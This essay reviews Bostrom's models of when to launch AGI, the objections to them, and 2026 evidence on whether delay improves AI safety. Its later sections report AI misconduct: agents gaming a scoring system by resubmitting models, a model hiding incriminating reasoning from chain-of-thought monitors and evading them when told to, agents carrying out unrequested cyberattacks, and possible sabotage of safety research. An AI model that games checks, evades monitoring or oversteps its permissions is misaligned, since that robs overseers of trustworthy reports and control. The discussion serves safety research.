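Here γ applies to years of life, whereas in Jones's models it applied to consumption. Bostrom's main value for γ is 0.26, so utility grows with the 0.74th power of *x*. He bases this value on health economics studies, which typically find powers between 0.65 and 0.85.

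This is mild caution. A person with these preferences refuses a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, but accepts the same bet if the chance of winning is above 60%. With a 3% discount rate and a life twice as good after AGI, launching now is better than never launching if the fixed risk is below about 61%, compared with 72% when extra years keep their full value. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, this caution increases the best delay from 6.7 years to 8.4.

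Even these more cautious people would launch at a high risk. Bostrom calculates how dangerous the launch would be on the best date:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.0% | 47.9% | 59.6% |
| 10% | 17.9% | 20.6% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 90% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

In most cases, the speed of safety progress matters much more than how dangerous AGI is at the start. At 10% progress, people who start with a 95% risk wait longer than those who start with 50%, but both launch when the risk has fallen to a little over 20%.

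Bostrom also tried an exponential utility function, in which caution increases as the stakes grow. With the same settings, it gives a delay of 7.4 years instead of 8.4. He found that the two functions give broadly similar dates, although the exponential one can imply much more caution when people discount little and expect a far better life. The studies he relies on concern lives of ordinary length, so they are weak evidence about how people would value their five-hundredth year. If people would place little value on such years, the acceptable risk could be much lower.

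### Who gains from an earlier launch

People alive today have an average of 40 years left, but the best launch date differs widely between them. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's timing formula, without discounting, implies that someone with 10 years left should want to wait about four months and someone with 60 years left almost 13 years. People in poverty or constant pain may also prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

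A prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Bostrom argues that this generally favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor would gain most from it. He says that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger, so their age profile does not give them more reason to wait.

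How much this matters depends on what makes someone badly off. If it is having few years left, old people get extra weight and the launch should come sooner. One could instead argue that young people are worse off because they have had less life so far. Bostrom answers with a case in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He doubts that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just for being younger. He prefers to compare the total length of people's lives. This also tends to favour an earlier launch in rich countries, because medical progress will probably let today's young people live longer than today's old people.

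Bostrom rejects the view that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond 70 adds little, which would favour a much later launch. On that view, young people have a lot to lose from a dangerous launch and less to gain from extra centuries, while old people have already had most of what matters. He thinks the view seems plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which successful AGI might prevent. He also cites a study by Tsevat and colleagues (1998) of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

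That finding is good evidence that old people still value their lives, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a life of 1,400 years is many times better than one of 80.

People also care about their families. A grandmother might want AI delayed for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want it sooner for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

### A pause once AGI exists

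In these models, people can launch AGI today, and safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom then drops both assumptions. He divides the time before launch into the years until AGI is technically ready and a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers could test the actual system, increase its abilities gradually and use it to help with their work. Progress would slow as they ran out of easy problems.

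He puts numbers on this as follows:

- Before AGI is ready, the risk falls by 5% or 10% a year.
- In the first 3.6 months of the pause, it falls at 70% a year.
- For the next year, it falls at 25%.
- For five years after that, it falls at 5% or 10%.
- From then on, it falls at 2%.

The risk falls by about 30% in the first 3.6 months and by nearly half in the first 1.3 years. The remaining risk then falls at a slower rate of 5% a year, or less than a quarter over the next five years. A risk that starts at 50% would therefore fall to 35% after 3.6 months, 26% after 1.3 years and 20% after 6.3 years.

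The table gives the best pause length when the slower rate applies both before AGI and in the five-year period. Future years are discounted at 3%, life after AGI is twice as good, and γ is 0.26. The risks at the top are for launching today.

| AGI is ready | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
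| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| In 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Many of the pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, because safety progress slows down at those points. Pauses are shorter when AGI comes later, since earlier research has removed some of the risk.

Bostrom assumes rapid safety progress after AGI but has not measured it. This assumption makes a short pause at that point look good almost automatically. If safety research on the finished system went no faster than before, most of the reason to pause then would disappear.

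### Why Bostrom would hurry first

In Bostrom's calculation, people can also shorten the wait for AGI. If AGI would normally be ready in five years and the risk today is 50%, the best plan is to skip the five years entirely and then pause for 1.3 years. If AGI is 20 years away, the best plan is to launch it in ten years instead, even at a starting risk of 95%. It is best to leave the arrival date unchanged only when AGI is close and the risk is very high. For example, if AGI is five years away and the risk is 80%, the best plan is to let it arrive on time and then pause for 2.2 years.

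Byrnes argued that bringing the last stage forward only takes away earlier safety work. This is true in Bostrom's model too, where hurrying makes the launch more dangerous. In the five-year example, the risk at launch is 20% if AGI arrives on time and 26% if people skip the wait, assuming a 1.3-year pause either way. But with a death rate of 2.5% a year, about 12% of people die during the five years. So a person alive today has a 72% chance of living to the launch and surviving it if people hurry, and 68% if they don't.

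At the real death rate of 0.8% a year, hurrying instead lowers the chance of surviving from 76% to 73%. Hurrying might still be better for people who discount the future or expect a much better life after AGI, but it would no longer save lives on average. This is a weak basis for speeding up AI, especially as Bostrom doubts that anyone can easily change when AGI becomes possible. He thinks people are more likely to choose the length of the pause deliberately, and that small changes to it probably matter more.

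### If the death rate changes

The world could become more or less dangerous around the time AGI is ready. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in the death rate would more likely be an increase, because new weapons or a war could raise it faster than new medicines could lower it. This is another reason to keep the pause short.

Bostrom tests both possibilities. The table shows the best pause if AGI is ready in five years and the risk falls by 5% a year until then.

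| Death rate during the pause | Discount rate | Risk today of 20% | Risk today of 50% | Risk today of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20, twice the usual rate | 3% | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 1 in 40, the usual rate | 3% | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 1 in 1,400 | 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 7.4 years |
| 1 in 1,400 | 1.5% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 22.2 years |

People would be much more willing to wait for AGI if they could count on a treatment for ageing that didn't require it, even if the treatment weren't available yet. Bostrom considers a case in which deaths from ageing fall by 90% five years from now. A 50-year wait would then be about as dangerous as a wait of less than ten years today, and most people could expect to live through it. Half a century of safety work might make AGI very safe.

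This is the clearest way in his models to avoid the conflict between safety and the lives of people now alive. It also makes the case for speed depend on how likely such treatments are without AGI, which Bostrom doesn't estimate. He says only that they are more plausible if AGI is several decades away.

Even if nobody died while waiting, it could be best to launch AGI fairly soon, because people who discount the future and expect a much better life after the launch would not want to postpone it for ever smaller improvements in safety.

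### Testing before launch

In the last model, nobody knows how dangerous AGI is when it is first ready. Its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, minus any reduction from earlier research. Safety work then lowers the risk as in the previous model, and researchers test the system each time the risk falls by another fifth.

A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk of killing everyone at that moment, so a system with a 40% risk fails 40% of the time. After each test, people revise their estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

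For example, if AGI were ready today, the average risk would be 50%, falling to 40% by the first test about two months later. A pass would lower people's estimate to about 24%, and a failure would raise it to about 64%. One pass is encouraging but doesn't prove much. Bostrom says the tests can pick out terrible systems but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

With tests, people choose a rule for when to launch, such as after a certain number of passes, instead of a fixed date. The table compares the best rule with the best fixed pause in three of Bostrom's scenarios.

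| Scenario | Average pause without and with tests | Average risk at launch without and with tests | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI ready now, later progress of 10% a year | 6.3 and 4.2 years | 15.4% and 16.9% | 2.95% |
| AGI ready in 5 years, 5% progress | 1.3 and 3.2 years | 20.2% and 17.3% | 1.31% |
| AGI ready in 20 years, 10% progress | 3.6 and 3.0 months | 4.2% and 4.2% | 0.06% |

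Testing can shorten or lengthen the average pause, because a system that keeps passing can launch early and one that keeps failing has to wait. It improves the expected result in all eight scenarios Bostrom tries, but by at most about 3.6%. He attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that tests are rare and not very sensitive. Real tests might also show researchers what to fix, which the model leaves out.

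However, the model assumes that dangerous systems are more likely to fail the tests. A deceptively aligned system might behave well in every test and then cause a disaster after launch, so passing would make people too confident. Tests are also useless if developers ignore the results. Bostrom stresses this because the benefit comes entirely from people's willingness to change the launch date.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

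Bostrom sums up his conclusions as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down once the system exists and people are deciding how widely to use it. He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use up its lead on safety work, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up.

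The advice to slow down at the end assumes that research on the finished system will make it much safer. If nothing can reduce the risk, there is no reason to pause, and Bostrom's simplest model applies. In that model, people who care only about their own lifespan should launch as soon as they can at any risk below 97%, or below 33% if success would give them only 20 more years.

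## 2026: objections to Bostrom's calculation and replies

Bostrom posted his paper on LessWrong, where critics and a few defenders debated it with him. Most accepted his arithmetic but disputed whether years of life are the right thing to count, who is entitled to take such a gamble, and how much longer AGI would let people live.

### Leaving out future generations

A commenter known as habryka compared the paper's moral view to that of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid it. He also asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned this way. Suppose people in 1800 had 30 years left on average and could take a gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. The gamble gives them 42 years on average, so under the simple model they should take it, but if they had, almost certainly nobody alive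 today would have been born.

Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct. He treats it as one part of a more complicated ethics, like one party in a parliament of moral views, and he thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. He added that governments rarely weigh distant generations either. They spend far more on today's citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, and they leave large debts behind.

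habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring at all. He expected almost any politician to call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived out happy lives. In Bostrom's models, this would be no loss. habryka's answer is convincing, and it matters because even a modest concern for future people changes the best launch date.

Another commenter recalculated the best launch dates for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best date for people who care only about themselves is about eight months away, and they can expect 1,120 years of life. People who accept 1,008 years can wait 11 years, which by Bostrom's formula lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. In every case the commenter tried, the delay was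 at least four years, and in many it was 10 to 20.

The commenter acknowledged that this sacrifice achieves nothing if the risk never falls. In that case, concern for future generations matters mainly in deciding whether to launch at all.

One reader also objected that if only living people count, and they always have about 40 years left, a calculation that recommends waiting three years might recommend the same thing a year later, and so on forever. This is a mistake, because the risk would have fallen during that year and the second calculation would recommend waiting two years. Bostrom describes a more realistic way for delay to become endless. The people in charge may prefer to wait because they are neither very old nor very sick, and by the time the agreed date arrives, others with the same preference may have replaced them. He expects competition to prevent this unless a single country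 or international body controls the launch.

Critics also worried about how people would use the paper. Jan Kulveit, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, expected people to cite it as support for faster AI in general, then retreat to its narrow assumptions when challenged. Bostrom called this plausible and said he has no special talent for staying on message. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the paper's caveat "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and consider future generations later.

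Readers may not understand the caveat even when it is quoted. The economics blog Marginal Revolution included the words "person-affecting stance" when it posted Bostrom's abstract in February 2026, but few people outside philosophy would know that this stance excludes everyone not yet born. This is a good objection to the paper's presentation, though it doesn't show that the calculation is wrong.

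Häggström declined to offer his own calculation because he judged the uncertainties so large that it would only give an argument a false air of precision. That is a fair warning about any single number, and Bostrom himself advises readers not to dwell on the exact figures. But the models are useful for comparing assumptions. Without some mathematics, for example, it would be hard to see that very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch.

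### What people want besides longer lives

Kulveit's main objection is that a count of healthy years leaves out much of what people alive today want. They also want their children to be happy, the world to continue and their surroundings to make sense to them. Because these wishes belong to the people the paper is about, the objection doesn't depend on giving future people any rights of their own. He also thinks the comparison with surgery fails, because it leaves out the patient's own preferences.

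Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, and pointed out that his paper already weighs concern for children against concern for parents. He thought AI could make the world easier to understand, since most people already use devices they can't explain. He left the most important part of the objection, the wish for the world to continue, unanswered, saying it belonged in the separate analysis of existential risk that he had put off.

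How much difference could this wish make? Let *K* be the value a person places on humanity's survival, measured in years of their own life. Someone who would only just be willing to give up their remaining 40 years to keep humanity going has a *K* of 40. Assume that humanity would last equally long with or without AGI. An immediate launch with a catastrophe probability of *p* is then worth

(1 − *p*) × (1,400 + *K*),

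while never launching is worth 40 + *K*. The table gives the highest risk at which people should launch immediately, using Bostrom's death rates and no discounting.

| Value of humanity's survival (*K*) | Fixed risk, 1,400-year lives | Fixed risk, only 20 extra years | Risk falls 10% a year, 1,400-year lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 97% | 33% | 19% |
| 40 years | 94% | 20% | 18% |
| 1,400 years | 49% | 1.4% | 10% |
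| 10,000 years | 12% | 0.2% | 2.8% |

Being willing to die for humanity hardly changes the result if success would bring 1,400 years of life, because that is far more than the 40 years a person would give up. It changes the result much more if AGI would add only 20 years. The objection therefore still applies, but how much it matters depends on how strongly people care about humanity and how much AGI would improve their lives.

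One defender of the paper doubted that most people care much about the distant future, citing falling birth rates across the world and the continued burning of cheap fossil fuels despite decades of concern about the climate. The defender also quoted a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked "in the most straightforward and unqualified way" did not find human extinction uniquely bad. None of this shows that *K* is close to zero. People can have few children and still want humanity to continue, and they can think extinction is terrible without thinking it is uniquely bad.

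Some people may not want the benefits. One commenter noted that many religious and conservative people see the pursuit of immortality as hubris and would dislike a world transformed by superintelligence almost as much as the end of the world. Another pointed out that societies give extreme longevity almost no priority and asked what policy would follow from the models if people placed no value on it.

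Bostrom's method still gives an answer if death rates are the same before and after launch and only the quality of life changes. If life after launch is twice as good, people should accept a fixed risk of up to 50%. If the risk falls by 10% a year, they should launch immediately only when it is below about 10%. So the case for speed doesn't rest entirely on a wish to live for centuries. The lack of public interest in living that long is also weak evidence about what people would choose, because they may not believe it is possible.

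Häggström suspects that if the average person were asked what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in return for living to 1,000, they would swear at the questioner instead of naming even 1%. He rejects the reply that people are confused and would accept the models' conclusions if they understood their own interests, and says that acting on it would be a kind of paternalism. His prediction is a guess, but the models also have a weakness, because they are based on assumptions about what people want instead of people's own answers.

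### Who dies and who benefits

Bostrom notes in a footnote that his catastrophe probability could also stand for the share of the population expected to die at launch. A commenter applied this reading to the 97% limit in the simplest model. If a launch were certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the other three 1,400 years each, the survivors would have 4,200 years in total, compared with 4,000 for all 100 people without AGI. The launch is therefore better under this model, though nearly everyone would find it monstrous.

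The commenter also argued that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse than killing 97% of people for certain. The surviving 3% could have descendants and rebuild, whereas the gamble would probably leave nobody. Choosing the survivors at random, or keeping families together, would not make the certain killing acceptable, so in the commenter's view the gamble is not acceptable either.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, under its assumptions, life expectancy rises at any risk below 97%. It isn't meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and the later models add considerations that it leaves out. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. People who care about equal outcomes as well as equal chances might also object more to a plan under which some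 people live for centuries and others die.

The commenter answered that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date for people who count only their own years comes when the risk is still 32%, which gives them a life expectancy of 774 years. On the second reading, the launch would kill about a third of the population so that the rest could live much longer.

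Bostrom's reply shows that he does not approve of the 97% bargain, but it also limits what his results can support. A rise in average life expectancy is not enough to justify a launch, so anyone who uses the models to argue for speed also has to explain when it is right to risk some people's lives for the sake of others.

Averages can also hide an unequal distribution of benefits. One reader wondered whether only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would get the treatments. In that case, even a perfectly safe launch would raise average life expectancy by less than five hours. But a risky launch can still raise the average when only a small share of people benefit. If one person in 300 got 1,400 years and everyone else gained nothing, the average after success would be about 44.5 years. An immediate launch would then beat the present 40 years even at a 10% risk, although 299 of every 300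 people would face a one in ten chance of death for no benefit.

Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country or people who take part in the launch might gain more than others, but he treats this as outside his paper's scope. His conclusions therefore don't apply to a launch that would mainly benefit a few people.

### Consent

Nobody can opt out of an AI launch that might kill everyone, whereas a patient can refuse surgery. Häggström's *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025) opens with a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. A sensible passenger would say no, because the jump would save only five minutes and carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

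The passenger could reach that answer without thinking about consent. A 1% chance of death shortens the life of someone with 40 years left by almost five months on average, far more than five minutes. Bostrom's case is different because the possible gain is so large. But if the passengers were dying and the only hospital was across the canal, some might want to jump, and the driver would still have to ask them.

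Häggström asks for informed consent from "a solid majority of the world's population". He doesn't demand that everyone agree, since that would amount to banning superintelligence. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent.

Bostrom didn't answer Häggström in the LessWrong discussion, but he replied to Kulveit's similar complaint that a social planner seemed to be making the patient's decision. He said that a patient can make the final decision and still want an analysis of the risks, and that one can study the consequences of a launch without settling who should decide whether to launch. He also expects the real outcome to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, and thinks the useful question may be how different people should try to influence them.

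The first part of this reply is right, because informed consent requires information and calculations like Bostrom's could provide some of it. The second part may be a good prediction, but a company can't justify exposing eight billion people to a deadly risk by pointing out that nobody was likely to ask them.

The consent objection doesn't depend on whether safety work can reduce the risk, so it applies even if premise 1 of the argument for speed is true. If waiting can't make AGI safer, people still have a claim to decide whether to take the risk, just as a patient can refuse an operation that will never become safer.

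However, a majority could approve a risk that a large minority rejects, and anyone who voted against the launch and was killed by it would have a serious complaint. People close to death haven't agreed to wait either. One can reply that denying someone a possible cure is different from exposing them to a new danger, though this is less comforting to someone who is dying.

It is also unclear how people could give informed consent when experts disagree so much. Voters would need some idea of the chance of catastrophe, the chance of a cure for ageing and how much safer waiting would make AGI. A poll on only whether superintelligence sounds dangerous, or only whether people would like to live longer, would leave out most of what they were agreeing to.

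### How long people would live

Several readers thought Bostrom had chosen the figure of 1,400 years arbitrarily. He agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary. He had used it to answer people who claim that even a fairly low risk from AI must reduce life expectancy.

Assuming a longer lifespan after AGI has little effect on the best time to launch. If people could live for a billion years and the risk fell by 10% a year, the maximum risk for an immediate launch would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. The assumption matters more if it is far too optimistic, since the maximum is only 6% if AGI adds 20 years of life.

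The treatments might also arrive long after AGI, because of delays like those with the covid vaccines. Suppose they take ten years to reach people after a successful launch. At Bostrom's death rate, about 22% of people would die in the meantime, and the expected gain would fall from 1,400 years to about 1,100. This barely changes the best launch date for the average person, because an earlier launch still brings the treatments forward. But the old and sick, who have the most reason to hurry, would be the least likely to benefit. Someone with five years left on average would have only about a 14% chance of living to receive the treatments.

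A failed launch might leave people alive but miserable. One commenter feared that an AI loyal to a few powerful people would let them dominate everyone else forever. Another replied that these rulers would have no economic use for servants once machines did everything better, and the first answered that powerful people often want dominance for its own sake. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, the simple model's limit on acceptable risk would drop from 97% to 49%.

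### Longer lives without AGI

Extra life from AGI is worth less if people can get it another way. One critic complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, even though most of his main results assume that medicine won't slow ageing without AGI.

The critic is right, and the effect on the simple model is easy to calculate. Let *c* be the chance that ordinary medicine gives everyone now alive the same 1,400 years without AGI. People who never launch AGI can then expect

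(1 − *c*) × 40 + *c* × 1,400

years. If *c* is 10%, that comes to 176 years, and the highest acceptable fixed risk falls from 97% to 87%. If *c* is 50%, the limit is 49%. So a person who thinks that medicine has a good chance of curing ageing unaided should be much less willing to gamble on AGI.

It would be a mistake, though, to doubt that AGI could cure ageing while assuming that medicine will do it without AGI, because if the biology is too hard, neither will succeed.

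Bostrom gave no number in his reply to these points. He said progress on longevity would be a good reason to delay AGI, but that it has been slow so far, and that expensive treatments would do little to lower the world's average death rate. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, in which case a pause should come as late as possible so that people would have the best available tools while they waited. He also warned that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could devastate the people now alive even if humanity later recovered. He thought the person-affecting view would favour a much slower approach to AGI if people were safe from both ageing and such disasters.

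Brain preservation could also reduce the harm of delay. In cryonics, technicians cool a person's body or brain after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If everyone who died while waiting had a 50% chance of revival after a successful launch, and the risk fell by 10% a year, the limit for an immediate launch would drop from 19% to about 10%. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that current methods preserve people well enough. However, hardly anyone uses them, and he sees formidable social obstacles. Even with preservation for everyone, the limit would be about 94% if the risk never fell, so the argument for speed would remain strong for people who care only about their own years.

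### Whether a pause would harm people

One defender of Bostrom's paper said that a pause would gravely harm billions of people, including the parents and other relatives of those who want it, by delaying medical progress. The defender accused the LessWrong community of avoiding this uncomfortable fact.

A critic objected to calling slower research a "harm", arguing that it only withholds a benefit nobody was owed. The critic compared it to a scientist retiring a year before she would have discovered a cure for cancer. Patients may wish she had stayed, but they can't sue her for their deaths, whereas they could sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer.

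The defender replied that a forced pause is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head. The scientist only stops helping, but a government that bans AI research prevents others from helping. This is a good reply, and it shows that supporters of a pause can't dismiss its victims just by calling their loss a forgone benefit. If AGI would have saved them, they die because of the decision to wait.

But the distinction between harming and failing to help doesn't favour a risky launch either. A developer whose system kills everyone has clearly harmed them, and bears more blame than a government that only slowed the search for cures. Someone who stresses the moral importance of harm should therefore worry at least as much about the launch as about the pause.

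The defender also admitted that the case for speed depends largely on the risk being low, which is a much more cautious position than the simple model allows. On this view, deaths during a pause still count heavily against delay, so its supporters have to show that the extra time would make AGI safer or give people a real say in the decision.

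## 2026: evidence on whether waiting makes AI safer

Nobody has measured how fast waiting would make AGI safer, so every model so far has relied on an assumed rate. McAleese guessed that the risk would fall by one percentage point a year, and Bostrom tried rates of decline from zero to 90% a year. In 2026, researchers did measure how quickly AI agents could correct known faults in other AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed some of their work that year and described what they wanted the time for.

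### Correcting known faults

Some of the best evidence that effort can make AI safer comes from an experiment in which AI did the safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten faults to work on.

| Fault | What the faulty model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
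| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
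| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each fault, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, where Kirchner works. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. After a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could read one another's results and repeated the cycle for up to 48 hours.

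A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result. A method that raised a model from 40% to 70% would close half the gap. The agents worked on three to five tests for each fault, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved the result on every one. Chen and colleagues also kept one test secret from the agents. They rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

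The agents' top method for each of the ten faults also improved the result on the secret test. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and nearly always reduced bad behaviour when an auditing program tried to provoke it in conversation.

The study compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

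The contest favored the agents, which could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the human researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results. Trying so many methods also gave the agents more chances of a lucky score. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison, and they say researchers at the leading companies might have done better. But an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the study paid its human researchers $150, so agents could make it much cheaper to search for fixes.

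In another test, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an audit of the same ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This somewhat supports the hope that each generation of AI could help align a slightly more powerful one.

The study shows that more effort can help with these ten faults, but it is weaker evidence on whether more years would help. The agents made quick progress because Claude Opus 4.8 existed, and no amount of money could have bought the same work in 2020. This fits Bostrom's assumption that safety research will speed up when AI becomes more capable, and it is a stronger reason to want extra time late in AI development than early.

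### From test scores to the chance of catastrophe

How much the probability of catastrophe falls when researchers close 85% of the gap on a test of deception depends on how much of the risk comes from faults that people can test for. Suppose the probability is 20%, with 5 percentage points from testable faults and 15 from untestable ones. Removing 85% of the testable part would leave a risk of about 16%. If 15 points came from testable faults and 5 from untestable ones, the same work would leave about 7%. Nobody knows which split is closer to the truth. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare faults as a problem for their approach, because the agents need a test to improve on.

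The models also need estimates of the risk at two launch dates, and the systems launched on those dates may differ. If a year's research halves the danger of a given system, but next year's system starts out twice as dangerous, the risk of launching hasn't changed. Results like these are therefore more relevant to a pause in AI capabilities than to a year in which AI keeps advancing. Chen and colleagues worry that safety might improve more slowly than capability as AI advances. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some serious faults may appear only when AI works on its own for days. They also haven't tested whether their fixes still work after long further training on other tasks.

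Some safety research has no reliable test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways automated research could fail. An AI might sabotage the work. The work might not find a solution, in which case people would at least know it had failed. Or the research might look convincing but contain serious mistakes that neither people nor AI notice, and people would then launch the next system believing they had made it safe.

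Bostrom's model shows how much people could lose by wrongly believing that waiting makes AI safer. If they think a 50% risk is falling by 10% a year, they should wait 9.4 years and launch when they think it has reached 19%. If the risk has actually stayed at 50%, this plan gives them about 560 expected years of life, compared with 700 if they had launched at once, because some people die during the wait and the launch is no safer.

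Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a system that tried harder might be better at it.

### Better behaved but harder to check

OpenAI's tests of its own models have produced mixed results. In September 2026, the company released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

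But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor. Models like this write out their reasoning before they act, and monitoring programs check this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehavior. Astra can control what it writes there better than Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such tests, and says Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall.

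The two results are hard to interpret together. If a monitor that used to catch 90% of misbehaviour now catches 45%, the number of warnings halves even if the model behaves no better. There is no evidence that this happened with Astra, and the company has other measures of Astra's behaviour. Still, a fall in warnings is weaker evidence of safety when monitoring has also got worse.

Later changes in design could make this problem worse. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of a "looped" design, which passes information through the same parts of a network repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, called for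 an industry-wide standard. If the experts are right, a few more years of ordinary progress could make AI harder to oversee, but an agreement on design might prevent this.

Anthropic's evidence is also mixed. After some of its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic examined their behaviour and found that one fault, biased reasoning, had become less common in its released models over time, which it thinks was due to changes in training. But its checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, though it says the most worrying behaviour remains difficult to find before release.

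### What the companies wanted time for

OpenAI slowed some of its work in August 2026, shortly before it released Astra. In the Hugging Face incident, named after its target, an AI company, a large group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. There were also early signs that Astra might reach the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the company's latest models intended for release.

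During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. It separated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems. It also began to require automated monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If the monitoring system reports a likely serious breach and staff can't determine within 30 minutes whether the alarm is false, they are expected to stop the work.

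OpenAI resumed work in stages, considering each kind separately and moving safety research to the new environments first. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold while it ran smaller ones to gather evidence of alignment, and much of the work on Astra had not restarted. Besides causing delay, the changes increased computing use, since monitoring required about 20% as much computing as the work it checked.

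These measures make an accident during development less likely, and OpenAI introduced them within weeks. That counts against the claim that no change in how people build AI can affect the risk. But it doesn't show how much safer the launch of a superintelligence would be, because such a system might overcome controls that contain today's models.

Anthropic's pause was longer but covered less. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company said on 30 November that it would postpone the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the time would be used to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. He promised to extend it if safety progress by January wasn't good enough. As of early December, the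 company had not yet decided whether to do so.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate that a six-week pause in this training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, thinks the true delay would be slightly longer.

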